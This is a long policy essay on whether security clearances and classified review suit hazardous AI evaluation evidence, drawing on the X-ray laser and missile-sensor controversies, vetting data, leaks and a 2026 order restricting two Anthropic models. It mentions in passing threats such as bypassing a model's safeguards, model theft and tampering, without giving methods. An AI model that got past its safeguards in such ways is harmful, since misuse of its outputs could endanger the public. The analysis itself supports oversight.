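The X-ray laser was a missile-defence weapon proposed for President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, nicknamed Star Wars. A nuclear explosion in space would drive X-ray beams powerful enough to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Livermore could test the idea only in underground nuclear explosions, which destroyed the device. Its scientists judged the beam's power by how brightly a set of reflectors glowed.

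Officials in Washington heard mostly good news. In December 1983 Edward Teller, who had led the development of the hydrogen bomb and helped found Livermore, wrote to the president's science adviser, George Keyworth, that test results were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. A year later he told Paul Nitze, the chief arms negotiator, that one module of a far more powerful version, "the size of an executive desk," could potentially shoot down every land-based Soviet missile. That version was mostly theoretical, and Livermore had not yet tried it in a nuclear test.

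Not long after Teller's first letter, Livermore scientist George Maenchen warned colleagues that the bomb could make the reflectors glow. Without separate calibration, nobody could tell how much of the signal came from the laser. Scientists at the rival weapons laboratory at Los Alamos later found the same fault. But in April 1985 Teller's colleague Lowell Wood briefed CIA director William Casey on results that Livermore later found to be wrong.

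Roy Woodruff, who ran weapons development at Livermore, thought Teller and Wood were misleading the government. He drafted a letter to Keyworth explaining that the laser was not ready for engineering, and another to Nitze in which he called a weapon like the one Teller had described "Not impossible, but very unlikely." Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that Woodruff not send the letters, and he did not. According to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), Batzel objected because he thought Keyworth, a physicist, already knew Teller to be an optimist, and because he did not want Woodruff raising budget matters with Nitze. Woodruff did speak to both men in person, but he never got to put his case to Casey or to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser. He resigned his post in October 1985.

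The public learned of the faulty measurement the next month, when scientists described it to the *Los Angeles Times*. Thirty members of Congress asked the Pentagon to postpone the next test until Livermore had fixed the problem. The Pentagon refused but promised in a statement that the next test would deal with the problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congressmen's Effort to Delay Laser Test Rejected by Pentagon*.

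Congress then asked its auditor, GAO, to investigate. According to GAO's *SDI Program* (1986), Livermore had measured the beam's power inaccurately in past tests, but the instrument had no "design flaw". GAO could not explain that second conclusion in an unclassified document, so readers had to take it on trust. GAO also found that Livermore had briefed the Pentagon's missile-defence office in June 1985 and returned with corrected data in July. Sources had told reporters that the July briefing used the old charts, and outsiders could not check which account was right.

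The 1988 audit weakens Woodruff's account. GAO compared Teller's and Wood's claims with what Livermore's managers had told the same officials, and found many of them similar. Three weeks after Teller's letter to Keyworth, Woodruff himself sent Keyworth and others a memo describing two of the three measurements as in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. Livermore scientists who knew the programme disagreed about whether Teller's statements were accurate. But GAO did not check whether the managers' information was accurate, or decide who was right about the physics. Representative Pete Stark called the audit biased and asked GAO to retract it. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989) reported that GAO had refused.

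The Energy Department also commissioned two investigations, one by John Foster, who later served on the 1990 warhead-safety panel. Both investigations concluded that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had spoken as individuals. The officials who had heard the two men told Foster they did not feel misled. The government cut the laser's budget sharply in 1988 and cancelled the last planned test in 1992, without having built a weapon.

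The programme had plenty of rival experts. Los Alamos disputed Livermore's results, and a White House panel that included Charles Townes, another member of the 1990 panel, had concluded early on that the laser was not yet a military technology. But Teller could write to anyone in government, while Woodruff deferred to his director, and neither Woodruff nor his allies could publish the data that would have settled the argument. The Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public* quotes John Herrington, the energy secretary, as saying that such disputes should be "fought out inside the lab", which Woodruff had already tried.

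### The 1997 sensor test

In June 1997 a rocket carried a Boeing infrared sensor into space to observe a mock warhead and nine decoys, which a working missile defence would have to tell apart. Boeing's subcontractor TRW later ran the recorded signals through its software, and the two companies reported that the software had picked out the warhead.

Nira Schwartz, an engineer at TRW, told the company in February 1996 that a planned addition to the software did not work. TRW fired her the next month. She sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf, and later added a claim that TRW had misreported the flight test. The Justice Department needed technical advice to decide whether to join her suit.

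The first review came from Nichols Research, a contractor already helping the Pentagon oversee the project. Its engineers ran the software through 48 simulated attacks, and it met Boeing's requirements in 45. But they gave the software nearly perfect advance knowledge of how each object would look, and they never ran it on the flight data. That would have taken about two weeks once they had everything they needed.

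A Pentagon fraud investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective, so the programme office turned to the Phase One Engineering Team, a standing group of advisers from federally funded research centres. Its members for this review were two scientists from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, two from Livermore and one from the Aerospace Corporation. Officials considered them independent because the centres' contracts require objectivity. In January 1999 the team reported that the software was well designed and worked properly, and that TRW had described its results accurately.

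The scientists had relied on the companies for much of their evidence. They used signals that Boeing and TRW had already processed, which covered about a third of what the sensor recorded, and they took their reference data from TRW's simulations. Their report did not mention that the sensor had not cooled properly or that its power supply was noisy. By the companies' own account, the sensor had exceeded its false-alarm limit by more than 200 to 1.

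The Justice Department relied mainly on these two reviews when it declined to join the suit in March 1999. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) later concluded that neither review had proved or disproved TRW's claim. The software had begun to rank one decoy higher near the end of the flight, and GAO could not tell whether the excluded signals would have led it to choose the wrong object. The companies had told the project office about the main problems, but in several documents over eight months that also used words such as "excellent". The Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted* reported that the Pentagon and the companies dismissed the audit as irrelevant because the Pentagon had since chosen a different design.

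GAO also asked officials at the National Academy of Sciences and the American Physical Society about the choice of reviewers. They described the five scientists as "insiders" who were unlikely to be very critical of the programme, and recommended panels that include both supporters and critics. The Pentagon official who had requested the review replied that he wanted people who already knew the subject and could finish in a month or two, but the review took about eight months.

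The team was cleared, expert and independent of the companies, but the programme office chose its members and set its question, and no critic with access to the same data could challenge its answer. Even the fraud investigator lacked neutral technical help and relied largely on a scientist with a strong interest in the outcome.

### Postol's letter

Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and a critic of missile defence, invited Schwartz to a workshop in April 2000. She gave him copies of a classified review from which the fraud investigator had tried to remove the secrets. On 11 May Postol wrote to John Podesta, the White House chief of staff, accusing the contractors of scientific fraud, and enclosed the documents.

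The Pentagon's missile-defence office decided that the enclosures still contained secrets and classified the letter. In June three security officers visited Postol unannounced and asked him to read a classified notice about the letter. He refused because he believed that reading it would stop him from criticising the programme in public. The letter stayed on the web. CBS News quoted a spokesman for the office as saying, "Just because it is made public doesn't mean it's declassified." Charles Vest, MIT's president, objected to treating widely available information as secret, according to MIT News' *Vest defends faculty right to speak out in defense classification controversy*.

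GAO's *DOD Security Classification* (2001) concluded that the Pentagon had followed the rules. The investigator should have sent the redacted pages to the missile-defence office for checking, and information released by mistake does not automatically become unclassified. The ban on using classification to hide errors did little to help Postol, because officials could point to real secrets in the enclosures. MIT Technology Review recounts a similar episode in 1992, when the Pentagon investigated Postol and classified his article after he used television footage to argue that Patriot missiles had almost never hit Iraqi Scud warheads.

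Postol also alleged that the Phase One team's report was fraudulent. MIT manages Lincoln Laboratory, so it had to consider the charge against the two Lincoln scientists. Edward Crawley, an engineering professor, spent nine months on a preliminary inquiry and recommended a full investigation. In 2003 the Missile Defense Agency, the successor to the office that had ordered the review, told MIT that the inquiry report was classified. MIT had recruited three investigators with the necessary clearances, but the agency ruled that they had no need to know (Brown 2005, *Provost Responds to Professor Postol's Allegations*). Secrecy News (2005) reported that three prominent scientists, Frank von Hippel, Richard Garwin and John Ahearne, urged MIT to stop managing research whose integrity it could not verify.

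The Pentagon began its own investigation in 2006, eight years after the team did its work. The investigator, Godfrey, who ran the Air Force's basic-research office, interviewed nearly 50 people and found no misconduct. In *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members* (2007), he nevertheless concluded that the team should have discussed the sensor's faults, and that claims by the Pentagon and its contractors about the test seemed "overly broad". The team could also have analysed about seven more seconds of data, in which the software still chose the warhead, though one decoy's score was rising. Godfrey blamed the Pentagon for part of the delay, during which memories faded and one important participant died.

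The two Lincoln scientists said they had written for only about ten people and that those involved in the test already knew about the sensor. Godfrey accepted this as a mitigating circumstance. But the Justice Department's lawyers, who were not missile engineers, had also used the report. A report for a wider audience would have had to explain the faults.

Several people still reject the official findings. A GAO analyst alleged that the 2002 audit had suppressed evidence of misconduct, which GAO's management denied. In The Tech (2008), MIT's student newspaper, Postol accused the university's administration of taking part in a cover-up. At each stage, the sponsor of the work controlled what its critics could see. A judge dismissed Schwartz's suit before her claims were fully tested, partly because the Pentagon would not release secret documents.

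### How much does the government over-classify?

In 1997 a bipartisan commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan reported that officials too often used classification to keep the public from understanding how the government made policy. Moynihan noted that officials had created about 400,000 new Top Secret items in 1995. The commission did not measure how many were unnecessary. It quoted Rodney McDaniel, a National Security Council official under Reagan, who thought only a tenth of classification protected legitimate secrets. It also cited a 1995 paper in which the Pentagon's inspector general judged the department's classification system fundamentally sound.

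Later estimates are also mostly impressions. At a House hearing in 2004, Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, put over-classification at about half. William Leonard, who then supervised the classification system as head of ISOO, thought the share might be higher. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 2001 attacks, said three-quarters of the classified material he had read did not need to be secret. In 2016 the chairman of the House oversight committee cited a range of 50 to 90 percent, roughly spanning the earlier guesses. Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, told two senators in 2022 that the system's flaws were harming national security, but gave no percentage.

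ISOO counted nearly 50 million classification decisions in 2017. Almost all of them carried an earlier decision over into a new document, as officials did with Postol's letter, and the total does not show how many were justified. The record of the panel that hears classification appeals is firmer evidence, because its members read the documents. Since 1996 they have fully or partly released well over half of the documents they have ruled on. This overstates the general rate of unjustified classification, since people appeal when they expect to win and old secrets lose their sensitivity.

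These figures give reviewers a reason not to treat a classification marking as proof that a page is dangerous. They don't measure how often secrecy hides a mistake, since a needlessly classified document may be accurate.

### Would openness have helped?

Scientists who publish openly make mistakes too, including about X-ray lasers. In 1972 John Kepros and colleagues at the University of Utah announced that they had made one. *The History of the X-Ray Laser*, in Optics & Photonics News, calls the announcement a "false alarm". Other laboratories could not reproduce the result, and physicists soon lost interest.

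In both missile-defence cases, insiders spotted problems without help from the public. Livermore staff questioned the reflectors, and Schwartz took her complaint to investigators with the power to act on it. Classification was also not the only obstacle. Batzel might have stopped Woodruff's letters even at an unclassified laboratory, and companies without government secrets also fire people who complain.

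Openness would have made more difference after the objections were raised. Other physicists could try the Utah experiment without permission. Openness would have helped less with the X-ray laser, because only the weapons laboratories could run nuclear tests, although outsiders could still have examined the calibration. It would have helped most with the sensor. Any competent group with the raw signals and the software could have repeated TRW's analysis, and the argument might have ended in months. The Pentagon had a reason to withhold the data, since an enemy would have learned from it which decoys worked.

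### The bearing on AI safety evidence

Two cases that became notorious because something went wrong cannot show how often closed review fails. The 1990 panel worked under similar secrecy and criticised the government effectively. If a secret review missed an error that nobody ever discovered, that failure would not appear in the record.

AI evidence should be easier to check in one respect, because a second cleared team can rerun a test on the same model for far less than the cost of a nuclear explosion or a rocket launch. An agency could therefore have rival experts check the results if it wanted to. Uncleared researchers can also test any model that is on sale, much as Postol worked from television footage.

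The Phase One review is the closer parallel. Reviewers who accepted a developer's scores for an uplift study without reading the transcripts would be relying on processed data, as the five scientists did. They could confirm the arithmetic and still miss a fault in the grading. Mingyan Liu wants research centres, including Lincoln Laboratory, to test AI models. A centre would not depend on the company's data as the 1998 team did, but its sponsor would again choose the question and control who saw the results.

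If the government could not classify the evidence, the developer, instead of the Pentagon, could refuse access. MIT could at least invoke a federal misconduct policy, and the Pentagon eventually investigated. If a company turned away an outside reviewer, the reviewer could rely only on the terms of a contract.

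## What security do clearances and classified settings buy?

Clearances and classified settings could improve a review of hazardous evidence by making leaks less likely, letting reviewers check a model's answers against government secrets, and encouraging agencies and developers to be more open with reviewers. There is a strong case that access to these secrets improves reviewers' judgement of nuclear and cyber evidence. Preventing leaks depends more on the security of the room and the number of readers than on clearances. How open developers are depends on what they expect the government to do with what it learns.

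### What vetting checks

An applicant for a US clearance fills in a questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators compare the answers with official records and, for a Top Secret clearance, also interview people who know the applicant. Some agencies add a polygraph test. An official then decides whether the findings suggest the applicant is dishonest, careless with rules, or open to bribery or blackmail. One Pentagon agency carries out about 95 percent of the government's background investigations, according to GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2026).

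Officials used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five or ten years, depending on the level of clearance. Continuous vetting now replaces those checks with regular computer searches of public and government records. An alert, such as a sign of criminal activity, prompts an investigator to look further, as GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) explains. About four million clearance holders were enrolled by December 2024, Defense One (2025) reported. The government stopped offering nearly all periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, a group of senior officials who oversee vetting, rated its own progress on managing risk "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

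Continuous vetting should detect when a reviewer is arrested or runs into serious debt during a review, but it is much less likely to detect a problem with someone whose records stay clean. Neither the first investigation nor the later checks show whether a reviewer can recognise a fraudulent email or understands the evidence.

### Rooms and penalties

An approved room protects evidence from outsiders and from people who have already passed vetting. Reviewers leave their phones and other devices outside. The computers run on networks cut off from the internet, so an attacker cannot log in remotely with a stolen password. The system can also record which files each person opened. These measures work well for bulky evidence such as the 6,829 conversations in the Amazon study, which nobody could memorise, but less well if the dangerous part is a single sentence that a reviewer can remember and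 write down at home.

A private company can copy most of these precautions. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* recommends on-site reading rooms, escorts, staff screening, accounts that switch off automatically, and logs of what evaluators did, all of which other industries already use. A government-approved room is also officially inspected against a common standard and designed by people who know how foreign intelligence services break in.

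Criminal penalties are the other deterrent. Under the Espionage Act, a person who leaks national defence information can go to prison for up to ten years on each count. The Atomic Energy Act allows a life sentence for passing on Restricted Data with intent to harm the United States. Stealing company secrets is also a crime, and Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert's study for the Royal United Services Institute mentions a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with economic espionage. But trade-secret law targets people who take information for someone's commercial gain or for a foreign government, so it would be a poor fit for a reviewer who posted a weapons plan online to make a point.

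The heavier penalties depend on whether the information is classified, not on the reviewer's clearance. Officials cannot classify most of a developer's privately funded biological or chemical evidence, so a cleared reviewer who leaked it would probably face much the same penalties as an uncleared one. For that evidence, a clearance would add little beyond the background check.

### Threats to evidence in reviewers' hands

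Hurel and colleagues list seven risks, most of which concern the model. Four are theft of the model, gathering enough knowledge to rebuild it, tampering with it, and bypassing its safeguards. The other three are accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the work ends. The study treats use of the model to cause harm as a possible outcome of these risks.

For evaluation data and results, the type of access closest to hazardous evidence, Hurel and colleagues rate accidental exposure as a high risk, stolen credentials as a medium one, and weaponisation as a low one, noting that threat models could help attackers choose targets. The low rating makes sense for ordinary test scores, but it seems too low for several hundred attack plans graded by experts.

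Their real examples show how ordinary the failures can be. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model ended up on a public file-sharing network. In August 2025 Google reported that hackers had stolen digital access keys from a chatbot supplier and used them to take large amounts of data from the supplier's customers. A contractor for Anthropic left a folder of training guidance open to anyone. None of these cases involved an evaluator leaking hazardous evidence, and a background check would have done little to prevent the last two.

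*Expanding External Access* lists knowledge carried between competing developers as a separate risk, but the study does not. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally pass on what they learned at one of them, just by knowing which approach worked. When the knowledge is a commercial secret, this mainly harms the company it came from, but when it is hazardous evidence, it could also spread knowledge of how to get past a safeguard.

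| Threat | How evidence could escape | What a clearance adds | What an approved room adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by a foreign state | Hackers steal a password, or a spy recruits a reviewer | Checks for debts and foreign ties that make recruitment easier; nothing against hacking | Networks that hackers cannot reach from the internet |
| A disloyal insider | A reviewer copies files and passes them on | Some screening, and alerts if the person's records change | Makes copying in bulk harder and easier to trace |
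| Careless handling | Someone leaves files on a laptop or in an open folder | Security training, but no test of carefulness | A great deal, because the files stay in the room |
| Access that outlasts the work | An old account still opens the files | Little | The account is useless outside the room |
| Knowledge carried between developers | A reviewer remembers one company's methods while working for another | Nothing | Nothing |

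A clearance might even make the last problem worse. If few AI specialists have one, the same people will probably review several developers. The need-to-know rule would limit this, but using separate review teams without clearances would too.

Hurel and colleagues recommend screening staff to guard against model theft, and basing access on clearance or the scope of the evaluation to guard against weaponisation. They combine technical measures, procedures and contract terms for every risk. For example, to keep access from outlasting the work, they recommend passwords that expire automatically, a checklist for ending an evaluator's access, and a contract that sets the end date.

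### The record of cleared people

By early fiscal year 2026, about 5.5 million people were eligible for a clearance, up from 4.6 million in 2021, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. That total includes vetted people whose current jobs do not involve classified information. GAO's figure for October 2022 is 5.4 million, which also includes some people in sensitive jobs who have no access to classified information. In 2019, 1.3 million people held a Top Secret clearance, according to ClearanceJobs' *How many people have a top secret security clearance* (2022).

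Some people with clearances have leaked on a large scale. Edward Snowden, a contractor who worked on the National Security Agency's computer systems, copied a huge number of secret files and gave some to journalists in 2013. Jack Teixeira, who did computer support for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared secret documents with an online chat group until his arrest in April 2023. Both held Top Secret clearances, and their jobs gave them technical access to far more than they needed to read.

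Snowden and Teixeira did not have the motives that vetting is best at finding. Snowden said he wanted the public to know about mass surveillance, and Teixeira was sharing secrets with online friends. A reviewer with no debts or foreign contacts might feel the same pressure to publish as Snowden if they believed a company was about to release a dangerous model.

Teixeira's case is more damaging to the vetting system because there were warning signs. His school had suspended him after a classmate reported hearing him talk about weapons, and police had refused him a firearms permit because of it. The Air Force's inspector general later found that some of his supervisors knew he had been looking at intelligence he did not need, and had not reported everything they knew. He began by typing out secret documents and later photographed printed copies at home, so the secure building did not stop him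 either. Teixeira is serving a 15-year sentence, while Snowden has lived in Russia since 2013, beyond the reach of American courts.

Two notorious leakers among millions of clearance holders do not show that vetting fails, because it may have turned away or discouraged many others. Some leaks also never come to light. Government statistics cannot show how well vetting prevents leaks. The clearance data GAO reviewed from seven agencies covered matters such as the number and speed of investigations, not leaks, and GAO found more than 60 percent of it unreliable. Nobody has published a leak rate for outside AI evaluators, so no one can calculate how much safer a cleared reviewer would be.

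The risk of a leak grows with the number of readers. Suppose, for illustration, that each reader has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a file in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 1 percent with ten readers and about 9.5 percent with a hundred. Vetting that halved each person's risk would cut the figure for a hundred readers to about 4.9 percent, still nearly five times the risk from ten unvetted readers. A developer worried about leaks should therefore cut the list of readers before it asks for clearances. It should also count the people who run the computers as readers, since Snowden and Teixeira both had such jobs.

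### Better judgement

A clearance also lets a reviewer use information that an uncleared expert cannot see. The nuclear specialists who questioned Claude could compare its answers with real weapons knowledge. Intelligence about attackers could be just as useful, because a safety case depends on assumptions about who might misuse the model. If an agency knew that the group most interested in a certain weapon included trained chemists, a reviewer with that knowledge would ask for a trial with chemists. An uncleared reviewer might accept a trial with novices, like Amazon's.

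A clearance helps a reviewer judge evidence only if an agency then briefs them on classified information. A software engineer who passes vetting still learns nothing secret about weapons programmes until an agency decides that the engineer's task requires it, and agencies guard their sources closely. The benefit also varies by subject, because governments hold secrets about nuclear design and cyberattacks that would change a reviewer's verdict, while much of the relevant chemistry is in textbooks.

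Secret intelligence can also be wrong, and the people who rely on it often cannot tell. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion the following year, investigators found no stockpiles. If a reviewer approved a model partly because intelligence suggested that no capable group was seeking a certain weapon, outside experts could not question that premise. The reviewer could reduce this problem by recording which conclusions depend on secret information.

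### Candour

Agencies can discuss classified information frankly only with cleared reviewers, but a clearance does not oblige them to do so, as the nuclear safety board's staff found in 2026.

Developers have reasons both to share information with the government and to withhold it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress on Executive Order 14409, says that companies that volunteer their models will probably get closer cooperation on security, but may also face more probing questions about the model's design, training data and red-teaming results. The briefing also says that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. This may make companies more cautious about giving officials their most worrying test results.

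Companies have also trusted uncleared reviewers with non-public information, which METR received from four leading developers under ordinary agreements. A developer might like that cleared reviewers must submit related writing to the government before publishing it, since this makes an embarrassing article less likely. Any candour gained this way would depend on the public being told less.

### Public facts and assembled facts

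These protections do little if the information is already public. Restricting access to a list of toxic chemicals that anyone can find in a database inconveniences reviewers without hindering an attacker. The same is true of a transcript if another company's public model gives the same answer to the same question, though an expert's assessment of that answer may still be worth protecting.

Some officials argue that public facts can become dangerous when combined. The Pentagon used this argument in 2026 to restrict the annual reports of its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether new weapons work before mass production. On 30 July the office removed the links to 25 years of reports from its public website. The Pentagon told Responsible Statecraft (*Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results*) that adversaries could use AI to "compile disparate,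 unclassified data points" into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The reports are now on an internal site that requires a government identity card, issued only after an FBI background check.

Critics do not believe this was the only reason. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, says the removal appears to break two laws, one requiring the annual report to be unclassified and free of restrictions on sharing, and another requiring the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website. The testing office's authorised civilian posts also fell from 126 to 30 in 2025, and it now oversees 152 programmes, down from 251. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) quoted a Military Times interview in which Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, called it "suspicious" to shrink the office just before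 asking for a huge increase in military spending.

In a letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected to the staff cuts and the removal (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They cited GAO's warning that the cuts made weapons with undocumented faults more likely to reach troops.

The Pentagon had also kept these reports off its website after the September 2001 attacks, although anyone could still ask for a printed copy. Tom Christie, who ran the testing office at the time, told the Center for Public Integrity that "the thinking was, why advertise that our weapons don't work". Christie wanted the reports back online and pointed out that the law already allowed a classified version for the sensitive details. During the Biden administration, officials tried to mark the reports as controlled unclassified information but gave up after public protest.

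The argument about assembled facts was a weak reason for removing these reports, although it is sound in principle and AI makes the assembling easier. Foreign intelligence services had up to 25 years to download the reports, many still opened in August for anyone with the direct address, and POGO has posted copies. The removal mostly affects ordinary readers and congressional staff. The argument also has no clear limit, because almost any accurate public document could add to a profile of weaknesses. Officials who rely on it should have to show what the combination reveals that the separate documents do not. The executive order on classification already requires this for collections of unclassified facts.

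Some AI evidence would pass that test more easily than the weapons reports do. A model's attack plan may contain only published facts, but it puts them in order and leaves out the wrong ones, and specialists' marks show which steps would work. Few attackers could do that themselves. A developer could measure the effect with a version of Amazon's trial, giving one group the published sources and another the assembled plan. If the groups did equally well, there would be little reason to restrict the plan. If the plan did help, that result would not hold for long, because a better public model might soon assemble the same facts for anyone who asked.

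### One store for many secrets

Moving evidence into government systems can also add risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive model details and cyber-threat data there could attract malicious actors. If the five developers that have testing agreements with CAISI each kept their own hazardous evidence, a thief would have to break into all five to steal what a single federal store would hold. Executive Order 14409 also creates a clearinghouse for information about AI-related software vulnerabilities, and a list of unrepaired flaws would be especially useful to a hostile state that stole it.

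A theft of this kind has already happened. In 2015 the government disclosed two breaches at the Office of Personnel Management that exposed sensitive records, including vetting files on more than 22 million people. The files contained debts, foreign contacts and other private details that applicants had disclosed to prove they could be trusted. A foreign intelligence service would want the same details when choosing whom to recruit. GAO reported in February 2026 that the Pentagon still had not finished the replacement vetting system, which it had planned to complete in 2019.

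Those files were on unclassified networks, and a classified network would have been much harder to reach from outside. It would not have been safe from insiders, as Snowden showed. Reviewers could avoid a central store by working at each developer's premises and taking away only their conclusions, but they would find it harder to compare one company's evidence with another's.

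## Whom does a clearance requirement shut out, and what does the review lose?

A US clearance requirement shuts out nearly all foreign nationals. It also shuts out people who lack a government sponsor or a cleared employer, cannot wait about eight months, or object to the conditions of holding a clearance. The smaller panel is more likely to miss a flaw in a safety case, and its members depend on the executive branch, which can revoke their clearances. The loss is smallest for nuclear evidence, where most experts already hold clearances, and larger in fields where experts work in universities, AI companies and foreign institutes.

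### Citizenship

Under Executive Order 12968, from 1995, only US citizens are normally eligible for a clearance. However, an agency with a compelling reason may give a foreign employee with special expertise limited access for a particular project, if investigators can check the past ten years of the person's life. The access cannot exceed what the United States would release to the person's own country, and under the rules for contractors it cannot include Top Secret information or Restricted Data. A British expert in model testing might therefore join a review of Secret evidence, but a Chinese expert would have almost no chance.

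There is no reliable current count of how many leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals. The best-known figures measure origin instead. Axios' *Most top AI researchers in the U.S. are foreign* (2019) reported a Paulson Institute analysis that found more than half of the country's very best researchers originally came from abroad. The institute later published a second Global AI Talent Tracker, which assigns researchers to the country where they took their first degree. By that measure, about 38 percent of top researchers at US institutions in 2022 came from China and 37 percent from the United States. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who’s Powering AI?* (2025), a think-tank briefing, concluded from the tracker that the United States was becoming more dependent on Chinese talent.

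Some of the foreign-born researchers have since become citizens, so a citizenship rule would exclude a smaller share than these figures suggest, though the share may not be much smaller among younger researchers. *Identification and Development of AI Talent in the United States* (Myers, 2026) reports that international students earned more than half of AI-related master's degrees in the United States, and a student who stays usually needs many years to become a citizen. The rule therefore most affects recent graduates, who often have the most practice with current models. Researchers who become citizens can apply for clearance, but investigators will ask about their relatives and contacts abroad.

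The case for a citizenship rule is that foreign governments recruit or pressure their own nationals. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) describes a widespread fear in Silicon Valley that Chinese employees will pass secrets to Beijing. Its example is a hacker who stole details of OpenAI's technology from the company's internal messaging system in 2023, but a citizenship rule would not stop a hacker. Matt Sheehan, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the benefits of working with Chinese researchers far outweigh the risk of espionage. His argument is about research in general, so a developer choosing five people to read graded attack plans could accept it and still be more cautious.

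### Sponsors and employers

People cannot apply for a clearance on their own. A government agency or a company with a facility clearance must sponsor them for work that requires access. An agency that runs a classified test may therefore control who can check it, unless someone else sponsors the reviewers.

Organisations face a similar obstacle. To get a facility clearance, an evaluator must have a sponsor and a need for classified access, and must satisfy officials that any foreign ownership or influence does not put secrets at risk. Several experienced evaluators are not American. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, name Apollo Research and Faculty AI among the firms that have grown up around Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

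Academics often have no cleared employer either. An older study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that about 74 percent of leading US AI researchers held university posts while publishing their work. Many universities do not allow classified research on campus, so a professor would have to join a cleared organisation as a consultant. Private cybersecurity firms may have few cleared staff too. SentinelOne, which has more than 2,000 employees, said in 2025 that fewer than ten held clearances, according to Zero Day's *Trump Signs Memorandum Revoking Security Clearance of Former CISA Director Chris Krebs*.

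### Eight months

In September 2026 ClearanceJobs reported the latest average times, in days, for people who work for government contractors:

| Clearance | Starting the case | Investigation | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 |
| Top Secret | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |

At both levels, officials take longer to decide than investigators take to gather the facts. Someone who applied for a Top Secret clearance on 12 June 2026 could expect an answer around 10 February 2027. By 22 September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both launched new models (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Executive Order 14409 gives the government 30 days to test a model, so an agency that starts looking for reviewers when the model arrives can use only people who already hold clearances.

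Official reports often give shorter times. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* gives 60 days, down from 157, for investigations for high-risk posts, which include those needing a Top Secret clearance. That figure leaves out the slowest tenth of cases and the decision stage. If it covered the same applicants as the 97-day average, the slowest tenth would have waited about 430 days for the investigation alone. The two groups do not match exactly, so this is only a rough guide to how long difficult cases take. Those cases probably include applicants who have lived abroad or have family there.

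The backlog may make things worse. The council reported that pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the quarter that ended in June. Other official figures are hard to use because they change. Jones noticed in *DCSA Processing Times* that the government first reported an average of 104 days for a Secret clearance in one quarter, then reported 92 days for the same quarter without explanation.

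According to the council, about 80 percent of workers start work on a preliminary decision, based on fingerprints, a clean form and a few quick checks, without waiting for the full process. But only about half the agencies supplied data for that estimate, and it covers many jobs that involve no secrets. A person who starts work on a preliminary decision may still not be allowed to read the evidence.

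People who already hold a clearance can start much sooner. Pentagon officials take about two days to accept someone whom another part of the department has vetted. An agency in a hurry will therefore tend to choose reviewers from the defence workforce, and may choose the same people repeatedly.

### Refusal and reluctance

Agencies refuse some applicants, but a refusal rate would leave out the people who never apply. Some of them dislike handing over details of their debts, relatives and past drug use, especially since the 2015 theft of vetting files. Others do not want the government to review what they write. Howard Morland and his editors declined clearances in the *Progressive* case, and Theodore Postol refused even to read a classified notice about his own letter.

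Researchers with Chinese backgrounds have a further reason to stay away. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites a 2021 survey of university researchers who identify as Chinese, in which 42 percent felt that the US government had racially profiled them. The survey was not about clearances, but people who already feel watched are unlikely to want to fill in a long questionnaire about their foreign contacts. Critics of the government, who are among the people a review most needs, may be just as reluctant.

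### Restrictions on foreigners in 2026

A reviewer can lose access because of nationality even when the material is not classified. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

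The government feared that hostile users could get past the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that other public models could find the same software flaws without a bypass. Outsiders could not easily judge the dispute because the government had not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) noted that the Commerce Department acted before the classified testing process under Executive Order 14409 could have started.

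The US government lifted the restriction on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. A week earlier, according to the German broadcaster DW, officials had let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

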